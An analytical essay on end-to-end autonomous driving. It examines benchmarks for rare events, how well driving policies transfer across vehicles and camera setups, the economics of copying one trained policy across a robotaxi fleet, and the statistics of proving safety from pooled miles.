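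Simulators that rebuild a recorded drive in three dimensions have gaps wherever the original cameras did not record, so their images break down if the simulated car strays far from the recorded route. A generative model fills these gaps with plausible content, but that content may be wrong. A real elephant may move differently from a generated one, and Waymo can hardly check the generated lidar data for a tornado against real measurements.

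Waymo presents the model as a way to prepare its cars for rare events. The announcement gives examples of scenes the model can generate, but no measurement of whether they prepare the cars. It doesn't compare a policy trained on generated scenes with one trained without them, or show that failures in generated scenes predict failures on the road. NVIDIA's experience with PilotNet is a reason for caution, because better simulator scores did not mean better driving on the road.

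A company with enough recordings could test directly whether artificial examples of rare events improve a driving policy. It could remove every real example of one kind of event, such as a lorry facing the wrong way, from the training data, then train one policy with artificial examples of that event and another without them. If the first policy handled the real events better, the artificial examples would have taught it something useful. The same experiment could show whether they made the policy worse at ordinary driving, for example by making it brake for harmless objects.

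A second limit of generated scenes is that someone must decide what to generate. An engineer can easily think of an elephant, but few people would have prompted for the combination in the Cruise crash: a second car, a pedestrian who landed low on the ground, a leg raised towards the next lane and an error in the map. Automatic variation could help, because a program can try thousands of positions for a fallen pedestrian even if nobody knows which ones will cause the software to fail. However, someone must still think of the right kind of scene to vary, which is difficult to do before somebody gets hurt. After the crash, Cruise ran extensive simulations of comparable circumstances to find out when the fault could recur, and the whole review took about three weeks.

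### A benchmark of rare segments

Most public test sets contain mainly ordinary driving. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) assembled a Waymo test set of 4,021 recorded segments that each contain something unusual. They searched driving logs with rules for situations such as a cyclist losing control, a construction zone or an animal on the road, and used Google's Gemini to look for odd objects. In a trial on 6.4 million miles of logs, the automatic search picked out 6,888 miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those, or roughly 0.03% of the total.

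These segments are rare compared with everyday driving, but many are far more common than the Cruise crash. At one mile in 3,100, a Waymo car driving 150 miles a day would meet such a situation every few weeks on average. The search works from a list of categories, so it may miss events that nobody thought to list.

The benchmark's score tries to solve a problem with ordinary open-loop scores, which penalise a planner for swerving left if the recorded driver swerved right. Human raters look at the critical moment of each segment and rate three possible paths from 0 to 10 for safety, legality, reaction time, unnecessary braking and efficiency. A planner's path earns the rating *s* of a rated path if it stays close enough to it. Otherwise, the score at each of two checkpoints, three and five seconds ahead, falls to

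*s* × 0.1^(*r* − 1),

where *r* is the error divided by the permitted error, sideways or along the road, whichever ratio is larger. At normal city speeds, the permitted error after three seconds is about one metre sideways and four metres along the road. A path that is 1.2 metres to the side of a path rated 10 therefore scores 6.3 at that checkpoint. The planner gets the best score that any of the three rated paths would give it, but never less than 4 for a segment.

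The best planner that Xu and colleagues list, Poutine, scored 7.99.

| Planner | Type | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Poutine | Vision-language model with written reasoning | 7.99 |
| UniPlan | Diffusion model | 7.78 |
| HMVLM | Vision-language model with written reasoning | 7.74 |
| DiffusionLTF | Diffusion model | 7.72 |
| AutoVLA | Vision-language model with written reasoning | 7.56 |
| Swin-Trajectory | Small network without a language model | 7.54 |

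These averages are hard to interpret because the minimum score is 4. A planner that turns right when every acceptable path goes left still gets 4. An average of 8 could come from a planner that was fairly good everywhere, or from one that was perfect in two-thirds of the segments and completely wrong in the rest. The share of segments with the minimum score would be more useful for judging safety. The test is also open-loop, so it scores only the first plan in a crisis.

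Xu and colleagues also tested how much training on rare segments helps. On a similar internal test set, a version of Gemini adapted for driving scored 7.14, and further training on the public rare segments raised this to 7.22. Views from several cameras brought it to 7.30, and generating several plans instead of one brought it to 7.39. The gain from the rare segments was small, but the training set has only 2,037 of them, spread over 11 categories, so the experiment doesn't show what a much larger collection would achieve.

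### Reasoning about unfamiliar scenes

A vision-language model has learned from images and text about far more than driving, so it may recognise that a mattress on a car roof could fall off, even if no driving log contains such a scene. Researchers hope a planner can use this knowledge to work out how to respond to an event it has never encountered.

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) applies the idea to rare driving situations by linking written reasoning to the prediction of the car's actions. Human labellers and an automatic program wrote explanations for driving scenes, and a language model graded the system's own explanations. The developers trained the system on labelled examples and then by reinforcement learning, and also tested it in a vehicle. A model can describe a hazard correctly and still plan a poor path, so a good grade for an explanation does not by itself show good driving. Measuring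 what the reasoning adds requires comparing planners that differ only in whether they use it.

The benchmark scores above do not provide that comparison. All three vision-language planners write out their reasoning before they plan, and they rank first, third and fifth of six. Much of Poutine's lead may come from its training. Its developers used the benchmark score as the reward in reinforcement learning, while AutoVLA's developers rewarded closeness to the recorded path. Xu and colleagues consider this difference the major reason reinforcement learning helped Poutine more. Training for the score is legitimate, but it makes the score a less independent measure of how well the planner handles rare events.

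Xu and colleagues also suggest that reasoning helps a planner benefit from additional data sets. The evidence is mixed. Poutine and AutoVLA both trained on extra data, but HMVLM trained only on the rare segments and beat AutoVLA. The planners differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the data.

Another obstacle is that vision-language models are slow. Huang and colleagues put the delay at 0.5 to 2 seconds per answer, whereas a car must update its controls every 0.02 to 0.1 seconds. In the Cruise crash, the car was about 6.5 metres from the point of impact when the pedestrian landed in its lane, and at its speed it would have covered four of those metres in half a second. A slow model could not have helped with the braking, but it might have helped after the car had stopped. The left side camera showed the pedestrian's lower legs the whole time, and waiting two seconds before moving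 would have done little harm.

Such models also sometimes describe things that are not there. Huang and colleagues avoid both problems by using the model only in training. To save computation, a small detection network passes a scene to the large model only if it finds an object that matters for safety. This could be a weakness in rare situations, since the detector may miss unfamiliar objects.

Their policy learned to avoid collisions even when the researchers removed the penalty for crashing, and it hit pedestrians and other vulnerable road users less often than any other method in the comparison. It also had the least severe collisions in every simulated town it had not trained in. But those towns differed from the training towns in their streets and traffic density, so these results are better evidence about unfamiliar places than about unfamiliar events.

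## Moving a trained policy to a different vehicle

A policy's weights suit the vehicle that supplied its training data. If a company copies them into another model of vehicle, the network does the same calculations, but its images may come from cameras in different places and its commands may produce different motion. The new vehicle may be longer or heavier, respond more slowly to its controls, or lack a sensor that the policy relies on. Its computer may also be too slow for the network. Engineers can correct some of these differences outside the policy, but others require different driving decisions, which the policy may never have learned.

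### Turning and stopping

How sharply a vehicle turns depends on its wheelbase, the distance between its front and rear axles. At low speed,

1 / turning radius = tan(steering angle) / wheelbase.

With the front wheels at 5 degrees, a car with a 2.9-metre wheelbase turns with a radius of about 33 metres, and a van with a 3.75-metre wheelbase with a radius of about 43 metres. If a policy trained on the car outputs steering angles, the van will therefore turn too wide. After 20 metres it will be about 1.3 metres outside the intended path, which could put part of it in the next lane.

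A policy that outputs a path avoids most of this problem, because the van's controller can account for the van's wheelbase and turn the wheels by about 6.5 degrees to follow the same 33-metre curve. But the path must also leave enough room for the vehicle's body. The rear wheels run inside the front ones in a turn, by about 0.4 metres for the car and 0.7 metres for the van when the radius is 10 metres. A path that just clears the kerb in the car may therefore take the van's rear wheel over it.

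Braking is harder to leave to the controller. A vehicle travelling at speed *v* and slowing at a constant rate *a* stops in *v*²/(2*a*). To take round numbers for illustration, at 25 m/s (90 km/h) a car that brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 45 metres to stop, while a truck that brakes at 4 m/s² needs about 78 metres. No controller can make the truck stop faster than its brakes and tyres allow, so the policy must keep a larger gap.

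Suppose the car in front brakes at 7 m/s² from the same speed, and the vehicle behind starts braking half a second later. A following car that brakes equally hard needs a gap of at least 12.5 metres, the distance it covers in that half-second. The truck needs the same 12.5 metres plus the difference in stopping distance, or about 46 metres. A policy that kept the car's usual gap could drive the truck for hours before a vehicle ahead braked hard and the gap proved too short.

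At 90 km/h, each tenth of a second of delay between a braking command and the vehicle's response adds 2.5 metres to the stopping distance. A policy trained on a vehicle that responds faster may also steer further when the new vehicle has not yet turned, and then overshoot. A truck's mass changes with its load, so even the same truck may respond differently on the return trip.

### When the cameras move

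A camera's height changes how far away things appear to be. On a flat road, a point 20 metres from a camera mounted at 2.5 metres appears at the same angle below the horizon as a point 12 metres from a camera mounted at 1.5 metres. A network that learned to judge distance with the lower camera would place the point 8 metres too close if it were moved to the higher one with no information about the change. A wider lens may make objects seem further away, because they take up less of the image.

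Hashimoto, Goto and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Viewpoint-Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving with 3D Foundation Model Priors*, compared planners on nuScenes recordings. They tested planners trained on the original camera views, without retraining, on images altered to look as if the cameras had been repositioned. The table gives the distance in metres between each planned path and the human driver's path.

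| Planner | Original cameras | 1 m higher | 0.7 m lower | Moved 1 m lengthwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAD | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| SparseDrive | 0.61 | 0.87 | 1.01 | 1.27 |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.57 | 1.46 | 1.21 | 1.57 |
| VR-Drive | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| World4Drive | 0.48 | 1.06 | 5.01 | 7.10 |
| Hashimoto and colleagues' planner | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 6.61 |

World4Drive had the smallest error with the cameras in their original positions and the largest when they were moved lengthwise, so a good score on one vehicle is a poor guide to how well a planner will transfer. VR-Drive's error hardly rose. It had been trained on artificial views from many camera positions, much as Pomerleau trained ALVINN on shifted images.

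Hashimoto and colleagues also found why their own planner failed when the cameras moved lengthwise. The planner receives each camera's position as an input, and those positions had never varied during training. When the researchers gave it the new images with the old, incorrect positions, its error fell from 6.61 to 0.51 metres, so the correct positions had done far more harm than the changed images. Giving a policy information about its new vehicle may therefore help only if the policy was trained on vehicles that differed in that respect.

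These results are open-loop. A planner that received no images again did well, with an error of 0.29 metres in every condition, lower than any figure in the table. Small differences between planners therefore mean little, but an error of 7 metres is hard to dismiss.

Bader, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), at Porsche and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, studied object detection rather than driving in *Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception*. They simulated the same scenes with 14 camera arrangements on vehicles that included an SUV, a sports car, a fire engine and a heavy lorry. Three of the four detectors they tested failed almost completely when the cameras' field of view differed from that in training.

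Training on several camera arrangements helped only partly. Bader and colleagues trained one detector on scenes from six arrangements, keeping the total amount of data the same. On three new arrangements, its accuracy was 38%, 71% and 48% lower than that of detectors trained for those arrangements. Even with familiar cameras, the best detector averaged only 0.16 on an accuracy scale from 0 to 1, so the losses may differ in size for commercial systems.

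Bader and colleagues devised a measure of how much two camera arrangements differ, based on the number of cameras and their positions, directions and fields of view. For three detectors, it ranked the difficulty of new arrangements fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.80. For the fourth, the correlation was only 0.10. The measure could help a company decide which vehicles to test first, but it can't replace the tests.

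Software can correct for a camera that points in a different direction, as long as the image covers the same area. Correcting for a different position is harder, because moving a camera reveals some objects and hides others. In their turning tests, Gao and colleagues tried to give each model images matching the camera height and lens used in its training. One simulator could render the right views. In the other two, the researchers had to rotate views from fixed cameras, which could be up to about 2 metres from the right place. Some of the failed turns in those two simulators may therefore be due to the camera positions.

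### Giving the policy the vehicle's measurements

A single policy could drive many vehicles if it were given information about the one it was controlling. *MVAdapt* (Oh and Park, 2026) tested this in the CARLA simulator. Oh and Park started with TransFuser++, a planner trained to drive one saloon car, a Lincoln MKZ. They left the part that interprets camera and lidar data unchanged and added a small network that takes in the vehicle's dimensions, mass, centre of mass, wheelbase, wheel radius, engine torque and gears. Another new component uses this information to weight features of the scene by importance. For a large vehicle, for example, it can give more weight to the space around an obstacle.

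Oh and Park trained the new components on about a million frames from 27 simulated vehicles, all driven by a rule-based program. They scored each test drive by multiplying the percentage of the route completed by a penalty factor. The factor starts at 1 and shrinks with each violation. Hitting a pedestrian multiplies it by 0.5, hitting another vehicle by 0.6 and running a red light by 0.7.

The original planner scored 80 in the Lincoln but averaged 19 in the 27 vehicles, where MVAdapt averaged 78. In 31 vehicles that were new to both, the original planner averaged 29 and MVAdapt 63. These included a very large truck, a very small car, and vehicles whose physical properties Oh and Park had varied at random within realistic limits. The original planner did better in this group than in the first 27, so the new vehicles were probably not harder to drive. MVAdapt's drop from 78 to 63 more likely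 reflects its lack of training on them.

The average also hides a poor result for the large truck. MVAdapt completed every route in it but scored only 30. A drive that completed its route but hit one pedestrian and one vehicle would get the same score. Further training on 37,000 frames from the truck, about 3% of the original amount of training data, raised the score to 62, still well below the 78 for familiar vehicles.

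The vehicle measurements alone were not enough for a policy to drive well in new vehicles. Oh and Park adapted two methods from robotics, gave them the same measurements and trained them on the same drives. The two methods averaged 33 and 37 in the familiar vehicles, and 24 and 23 in the new ones, which was worse than the original planner without adaptation.

Some of the original planner's drop from 80 to 19 may come from the controller rather than the policy. TransFuser++ outputs a path, so a suitable controller should handle much of the difference in steering between vehicles, but Oh and Park used one controller with fixed settings for all of them. MVAdapt may partly have learned to plan paths that compensate for that controller. A useful comparison would be the original planner with a controller tuned for each vehicle, which a carmaker would probably try first.

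MVAdapt's list of measurements also leaves out braking strength, which the stopping example above depends on. Oh and Park leave tests on real vehicles to later work, along with differences in steering response and delay.

Another approach is to vary the vehicle throughout training. *TerraTransfer* (2026), which builds on Apple's self-play work, gives each simulated car a random size at the start of a drive. It also draws four random multipliers between 0.5 and 1.5 that change how the car moves, including its response to throttle and steering. The policy receives all these numbers, so it can learn how they should affect its driving. But the cars are only 3.5 to 5.5 metres long, so this training would give a policy no experience of a heavy truck.

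### Waabi's move from a Peterbilt to a Volvo

Waabi, a Canadian company that develops self-driving trucks, announced in June 2026 that software trained to drive a Peterbilt 579 had driven a Volvo VNL Autonomous on highways and city streets (Waabi, 2026). The company says it used no new recordings, simulated data or fine-tuning. If that is correct, this is zero-shot transfer in the strict sense, unlike much of Wayve's driving in new cities.

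The Volvo truck had a different shape and control system, and its sensors were in different places. Waabi founder Raquel Urtasun said in FreightWaves' *Waabi proves autonomous truck generalization with Volvo Autonomous Solutions* that the company still used the "same model" and did not change its software. She estimated that such a move usually takes the industry more than a year of engineering. Waabi reports that on its first outing the truck changed lanes, responded to traffic lights, made right turns and U-turns, and handled three-way junctions.

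Urtasun credits the design of the system, which considers several possible actions and their consequences before choosing one. This is plausible, because if the system predicts how a particular truck will move, engineers may be able to replace only the description of the truck. But Waabi has not published an experiment that separates the effect of this design from that of its training data. The company also used its simulator to develop the system, and did not state in its announcement whether the simulated trucks varied in their sensors or handling. If they did, the Volvo would have been more familiar to the system than the claim suggests.

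The claim that the move needed no engineering also depends on what counts as engineering. Waabi and Volvo worked together to fit the software to the truck, which Volvo had designed to accept driving systems from different partners. Somebody presumably had to supply the sensor positions and connect the software to the steering and brakes. This work may take much less effort than retraining, but it is still part of moving a policy, and Volvo may have done much of it in advance.

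The two trucks also have more in common than Waabi's description of "fundamentally different embodiments" implies. Both belong to Class 8, the heaviest class of American road truck. Their stopping distances probably differ by much less than the 33 metres in the earlier example of a car and a truck. Urtasun expects the same system to drive smaller trucks and robotaxis, but success with a second heavy truck is weak evidence for that.

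The main gap in the evidence is in the testing. Waabi reports that the truck drove without human intervention from the first mile, but gives no total distance, number of drives or list of routes. A short drive without interventions would prove little. After 100 miles without a takeover, the true rate could still be as high as one every 33 miles, at the usual 95% confidence limit. Both companies that described the result have a commercial interest in it, and neither has published an independent test. Running the Peterbilt and the Volvo on the same routes, with an outside observer counting takeovers, would show whether the software drives equally well in both.

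Waabi and Volvo have not treated the first drives as proof that the truck can operate alone. *Waabi COO says company's autonomous trucks are ready for deployment* (Nichols, 2026) reports that Waabi expected to deploy across the southern United States by 2027, after Volvo completed its technical validation. On 5 October 2026, Volvo (2026) announced that the trucks had begun carrying customers' freight between Dallas and Houston, with an observer in the driver's seat. Zero-shot transfer may have saved the companies a round of training, but they still have to show that the new combination of truck and software is safe.

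### Transfer with preparation at Waymo and Wayve

Waymo's fifth-generation system ran on the Jaguar I-PACE. Highways News' *Waymo begins fully autonomous operations with sixth-generation Driver* reports that the sixth generation has 13 cameras instead of 29, four lidars instead of five, and six radars. The sensor count fell by 42%. Because the new cameras have a higher resolution, the network does not necessarily receive less information from fewer cameras, but it does receive a different set of images.

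Waymo (2024) presented the new system in August 2024, after thousands of miles on real roads and millions in simulation. The company reported that experience from earlier hardware greatly reduced the driving needed to train and validate the new models, but it did not claim zero-shot transfer. Some of that experience should carry over easily. For example, recordings of pedestrians crossing a road remain useful for predicting how other pedestrians will move, regardless of the camera used. The parts of a network that interpret raw images depend much more on the particular sensors.

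Waymo also predicted that the new system would be ready to drive without a person behind the wheel in "about half the time", but did not specify the period it was comparing with. Driverless operation began in February 2026, 18 months after the presentation, on a new vehicle called the Ojai. CleanTechnica's *6th Generation Waymo Driver Launches into Life* (2026), which reprints Waymo's announcement, reports that the first passengers were employees and their guests.

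The next vehicle, the Hyundai IONIQ 5, uses the same generation of hardware, but Waymo adjusts the sensor arrangement for each model. In July 2026, Waymo began driving the Hyundai autonomously with a specialist on board, to validate the system before removing the specialist. The Ojai had by then been driving without anyone at the wheel for about five months, but Waymo evidently did not consider that experience enough to skip supervised testing in the Hyundai.

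Waymo's good safety record comes mostly from older vehicles with more sensors. Its figures up to June 2026 cover 271 million driverless miles, and the company had driven nearly 200 million of them by the time the sixth generation began driverless operation. These results are still relevant, since the new system builds on the old one, but Waymo would need to publish separate crash rates to show that the new vehicles are equally safe.

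Wayve has also moved its driving model from cars to a van. Its video about the project covers training in simulation, fitting the model to the vehicle, and a lesson about "targeted data", which suggests that Wayve prepared the model for the move instead of copying it unchanged. The video's description gives no takeover rate for the van or the car, so it doesn't show how much performance the model lost or recovered.

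### When the computer is different

A copied policy also needs a computer that can run it fast enough. Suppose a network plans ten times a second on a new computer but five times a second on an older one. At 25 m/s, a vehicle with the older computer travels 5 metres between plans instead of 2.5. Engineers can speed up the network by storing its weights at lower precision or by distilling it into a smaller one, as Waymo does. Either change can alter the policy's behaviour, so engineers need to test the faster version separately.

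Tesla has this problem among its own cars. Newer Teslas have a faster computer, Hardware 4, and higher-resolution cameras than cars with Hardware 3. In late 2024, Tesla released version 13 of Full Self-Driving (Supervised) for Hardware 4 cars, while Hardware 3 cars stayed on version 12. In January 2025, Musk said Tesla would have to replace the Hardware 3 computers of customers who had bought Full Self-Driving.

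Two Teslas of the same model, running a product with the same name, could therefore have different policies. Results from one policy were not direct evidence about the other, and one might have a fault that the other lacked. Counting all Teslas as a single fleet would hide this difference.

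## One policy in 4,488 vehicles: what copying saves

In November 2026, Waymo filed two recalls of its driving software. Each appears to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The vehicles carry two generations of hardware, so they may not all use exactly the same weights. But Waymo trains large models centrally and distils them into the smaller networks that run in its cars, so it does most of the training once instead of 4,488 times.

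### A search and a file

Training is a search for good weights. The program usually starts from random values, measures the network's error on some examples, moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. Engineers also try different designs and mixtures of data, and discard most of them. For their study of scaling at Waymo, Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 networks on 447,000 hours of driving.

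The search produces a file. The largest of those 84 networks had 118 million weights, or 472 megabytes at four bytes each. Sending it to 4,488 vehicles would take about 2.1 terabytes of data, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. The vehicles don't need the recordings, the data centre or the engineers that produced the file.

### The cost per vehicle

Let *F* be the one-off cost of learning, *N* the number of vehicles that use the result, and *c* what each vehicle still needs, such as sensors, a computer and upkeep. Then

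cost per vehicle = *F*/*N* + *c*.

Waymo discloses neither *F* nor *c*. General Motors had put more than $10 billion into Cruise by the time it stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. That is only a rough guide to *F*, because much of the money paid for things other than training. The table assumes *F* = $10 billion and *c* = $150,000.

| Date | Vehicles | Learning cost per vehicle | Total cost per vehicle |
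|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 1,212 | $8.25 million | $8.40 million |
| January 2026 | 3,067 | $3.26 million | $3.41 million |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | $2.58 million | $2.73 million |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | $2.23 million | $2.38 million |
| End of 2027 (planned) | 20,000 | $0.50 million | $0.65 million |

The vehicle numbers do not all cover the same set of vehicles. The first comes from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) and covers only cars that had used software from before November 2024. NHTSA estimated the January figure when it opened an investigation, and the June figure comes from a recall letter by NHTSA (2026). Both count only fifth-generation systems. The plan for 20,000 cars comes from an InsideEVs headline; InsideEVs also published Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*.

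With these assumptions, learning makes up 94% of the average cost per vehicle in a fleet of 4,488, and would still make up half in a fleet of about 67,000. Adding a vehicle costs only $150,000 because the policy already exists, but the average cost approaches that figure only in a very large fleet. *F* also keeps growing as the company trains new versions.

Wayve hopes to increase *N* by supplying many carmakers with the same model. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, describes the need to "amortize our costs over one large intelligence". If Wayve built a separate network for each customer, it would pay much of *F* each time.

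Epoch AI, a research institute, calls this property "train once, deploy many", and argues that it justifies spending far more on training one model than anyone could spend on training one person. In its simplified model, output is proportional to *I* × *T*ᵅ, where *T* is the computation used for training, *I* is the computation used to run the copies, and α measures how well one can replace the other. Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that α is around 1, with substantial uncertainty. If α is 1, doubling both *T* and *I* would quadruple the output, because twice as many copies would run and each would use its computation twice as well.

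This model fits driving only loosely, since each extra copy of a driving policy needs another car as well as more computation. But the trade-off between training and running a network still matters for cars, and a larger fleet makes it worth spending more on *F* to reduce *c*. Suppose Waymo could distil its policy into a network that drove equally well on a computer costing $1,000 less. That would justify up to about $4.5 million of extra training for 4,488 vehicles, and up to $20 million for 20,000 vehicles.

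### Fifty hours for every new driver

People cannot copy a skill from one brain to another, so every new driver has to practise. Many American states require teenagers to do about 50 hours of supervised driving. If 4,488 learners each need 50 hours, they need 224,400 hours in total, all with a supervisor beside them. The next 4,488 learners will need just as many.

The 447,000 hours of driving in the Waymo study are about twice that total, or roughly 100 hours for each vehicle in the fleet. With 8,940 vehicles, it would be 50 hours each. The true figure is probably much higher, because this is only one of Waymo's data sets and excludes its simulated driving. But the hours per vehicle will fall if the fleet grows faster than the training data, while the hours per human learner stay the same.

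A new driver with fifty hours of practice is still less safe than an experienced one. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety puts the fatal crash rate per mile of American drivers aged 16 to 19 at nearly three times that of drivers aged 20 and over. Some of this difference comes from youth rather than inexperience. Gershon, Ehsani and colleagues (2018) separated the two better by following 90 teenagers in Virginia with cameras in their cars. The teenagers were eight times as likely to have a crash or near miss in their first three months with a licence as in their last three months of supervised driving. Age can explain little of this increase because the teenagers hardly aged between the two periods, but they also no longer had an adult beside them.

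A new copy of a policy has no novice period in situations the policy already handles. Vehicle number 4,489 will drive as well on its first day as the other 4,488, provided its hardware matches theirs. The policy itself went through a novice period only once, in simulation and with safety drivers supervising.

However, a copy with fixed weights doesn't learn from its own driving. A teenager who has a fright on a wet bend may take the next one more slowly, but the car will approach it the same way until the company changes the software. Any situation the policy hasn't learned to handle is therefore a weakness in every car that runs it.

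### LeCun's 20 hours

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Facebook's chief AI scientist, used driving to argue that machines learn inefficiently. In *Learning From Observation*, he wrote that many people learn to drive fairly safely in about 20 hours, while imitation learning takes hundreds of thousands of hours and reinforcement learning takes millions. He concluded that researchers were "missing something big", and he was still using the 20-hour figure in a talk four years later (LeCun, 2024).

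His explanation is that people have a world model, which they can use to predict what will happen next. They build most of it through observation, long before they drive. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) gives the example of a teenager who has never driven on snow but knows it is slippery and can predict that driving aggressively may cause a skid.

The size of the gap depends on what counts as learning to drive. ALVINN learned to follow a road in under five minutes. NVIDIA's 2016 network learned to keep to its lane from 72 hours of recordings, but a person still had to take over about every five minutes. A person with 20 hours of practice is not yet a safe driver either. But the 447,000 hours in the Waymo study are more than 20,000 times LeCun's figure for people, so a better definition is unlikely to eliminate the gap.

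One reply is that the company pays for the machine's long training only once. Simulated practice can also be very cheap. Cornelisse and colleagues' self-play experiment simulated 63 years of driving, or about 550,000 hours, in 15 hours on one consumer graphics processor. This reply is convincing on cost if the fleet is large enough. Waymo's cars also have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the areas where they operate, so Meta AI's 2022 claim that machines could not match people's reliability now looks too broad.

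Another reply is that the comparison leaves out the teenager's years of life experience. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how the brain learns, agrees that this makes it misleading to compare 30 hours of a teenager's practice with all of Waymo's training data. But he argues that no known general learning algorithm could learn to drive as well as a person from 30 hours in a real car, even after the equivalent of 18 years of exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading. If such an algorithm existed, Byrnes reasons, somebody would have used it, since that would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

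His opponent in the discussion thinks the missing ideas are less exotic. He gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing reinforcement learning method could match human drivers after about two years of varied real driving. This version would need over 1,000 times the memory of Tesla's current car computers. That could explain why nobody has built such a system, but it doesn't support the claim that machines learn as efficiently as people, because two years of continuous driving is about 17,500 hours, nearly 900 times LeCun's figure.

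LeCun proposes training networks by self-supervision, so that they acquire background knowledge without labels. His design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, turns one segment of a video into a summary and learns to predict the summary of the next. It can leave out details that hardly affect driving, such as the exact position of each leaf beside a road. Companies are trying related ideas. *Learning to Drive is a Free Gift* (Herau, 2026) describes pretraining a driving model on millions of unlabelled dashcam clips, by analogy with the road sense people have before they drive.

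The Boston and Singapore experiments only partly support this proposal, because I-JEPA, a still-image version of LeCun's design, did not reliably help in both directions.

Training a policy once and copying it to every vehicle also doesn't make it learn faster from a new situation. Hogan recalls first encountering a rolling roadblock in California, where police cars zigzag across all the lanes with their lights on to hold back traffic. He didn't know what it was, but he slowed down and stayed behind. A Waymo car that encountered one tried to get past. The anecdote illustrates the kind of common sense LeCun has in mind, though it doesn't show how drivers in general would react.

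A fleet can partly make up for slow learning by collecting examples faster than any person. If the 4,488 vehicles each drive 150 miles a day, they will record 100 examples of an event that happens once in a million miles in about five months. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would expect to meet it once in 83 years.

But those 100 encounters put other road users at risk, whereas a person may work out a safe response the first time. Spreading the training cost over more vehicles does not reduce that risk, so LeCun's argument still matters for safety, even if it is now much weaker as an argument about cost.

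### How copies can share what they learn

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, says copies have another advantage because they can learn separately and share the results. In a BBC interview in May 2023, he compared this to 10,000 people who all automatically know whatever any one of them learns.

This is possible because digital networks with the same design and weights compute the same function. Suppose *n* copies each process a different set of examples, all of the same size. Copy *i* calculates its gradient *g*ᵢ, a list of numbers showing how its error would change if each weight increased slightly. A program then averages these lists and changes the weights of every copy by

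−η × (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₙ)/*n*,

where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Since all the copies had the same weights to begin with, the average is what a single network would have calculated from all the examples together. Each copy has now learned from data that only the others processed, and all of them are still identical.

People can't share knowledge this way because no two brains have the same connections. The strength of a connection in an instructor's brain would be useless in a pupil's, so the instructor has to explain and demonstrate, and the pupil has to practise. Hinton considers this very slow compared with copying weights.

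Data centres routinely use this kind of averaging to train one network on many processors. Robotaxis, as far as their makers disclose, make recordings as they drive rather than exchange gradients. The company selects some of the recordings, retrains the policy centrally, tests the result and releases it to the fleet, so the car that met a new situation gets the retrained policy no sooner than the others do.

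There are good reasons for this delay. A car on the road often gets no feedback on what the right action would have been, and its computer is needed for driving. Cars that changed their own weights would be harder to test. If they learned separately for a long time, averaging their networks might produce one that works worse than any of them.

*ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) lists three main challenges for Waymo's training systems: learning quickly from the latest driving, picking out the most valuable data, and training larger models on bigger data sets. Wayve has similar problems. Kendall told Sequoia Capital that driving data quickly amounts to tens or hundreds of petabytes, so Wayve uses software to find unusual events and situations its model handles poorly, then concentrates training on them. About 50 Wayve developers work on one main production model.

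A mistake in choosing the data limits what all the copies can learn. If the selection software doesn't flag an event as unusual, a car may record it without any effect on the next policy. The fleet therefore differs from Hinton's example of 10,000 people who all know whatever one of them learns, because it learns only from the data the company notices and keeps.

Once a new version is ready, however, every vehicle gets it quickly. When Waymo filed its school bus recall in December 2025, every affected vehicle already had the new software, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo finished distributing one of its November 2026 fixes on 6 November, 13 days before it filed the recall. A road safety campaign could not change the habits of 4,488 human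 drivers that quickly, though the new version may not fix the problem.

### Pooled miles as evidence

Copying also lets us pool evidence about safety. If one copy of a policy drives a million miles without a crash, that is evidence about every copy that runs the same software on the same hardware in similar conditions. The same record from a person would be little evidence of how safely another person drives.

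In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how many miles such evidence requires. Let *p* be the chance of a death in any one mile. The chance of driving *n* miles without a death is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the death rate is below *p*, the cars must drive far enough that a fleet with that rate would have only a 5% chance of a clean record. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

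*n* = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*.

The American death rate in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles, so *p* = 0.0000000109 and *n* is about 275 million miles. At 150 miles a day per car, one car would need about 5,000 years to drive that far, and a fleet of 4,488 cars would need about 13 months.

The assumption of 150 miles a day per vehicle is realistic. Tsui puts Waymo's driverless total at more than 170 million miles by the end of 2025, and Waymo reports more than 270 million by the end of June 2026. Over those six months, the fleet drove about 550,000 miles a day and grew from roughly 3,100 to 3,900 vehicles, which works out to around 160 miles a day per vehicle.

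Waymo has therefore driven almost the distance required of a fleet with no deaths. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million. Deaths in crashes the robotaxi did not cause also count, because the human rate includes every death on the road. Waymo's public summary combines fatal and serious-injury crashes, so it doesn't show which requirement applies. The national rate is also an imperfect standard for cars that drive mostly on city streets.

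Showing that a fleet is safer than human drivers, and by how much, takes far longer. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if a fleet's true death rate were 20% below the human rate, it would have to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the improvement with 95% confidence. Waymo's present fleet would need 46 years to drive that far. If the fleet's death rate were half the human rate, their formula gives about 1.1 billion miles, which would take Waymo between four and five years.

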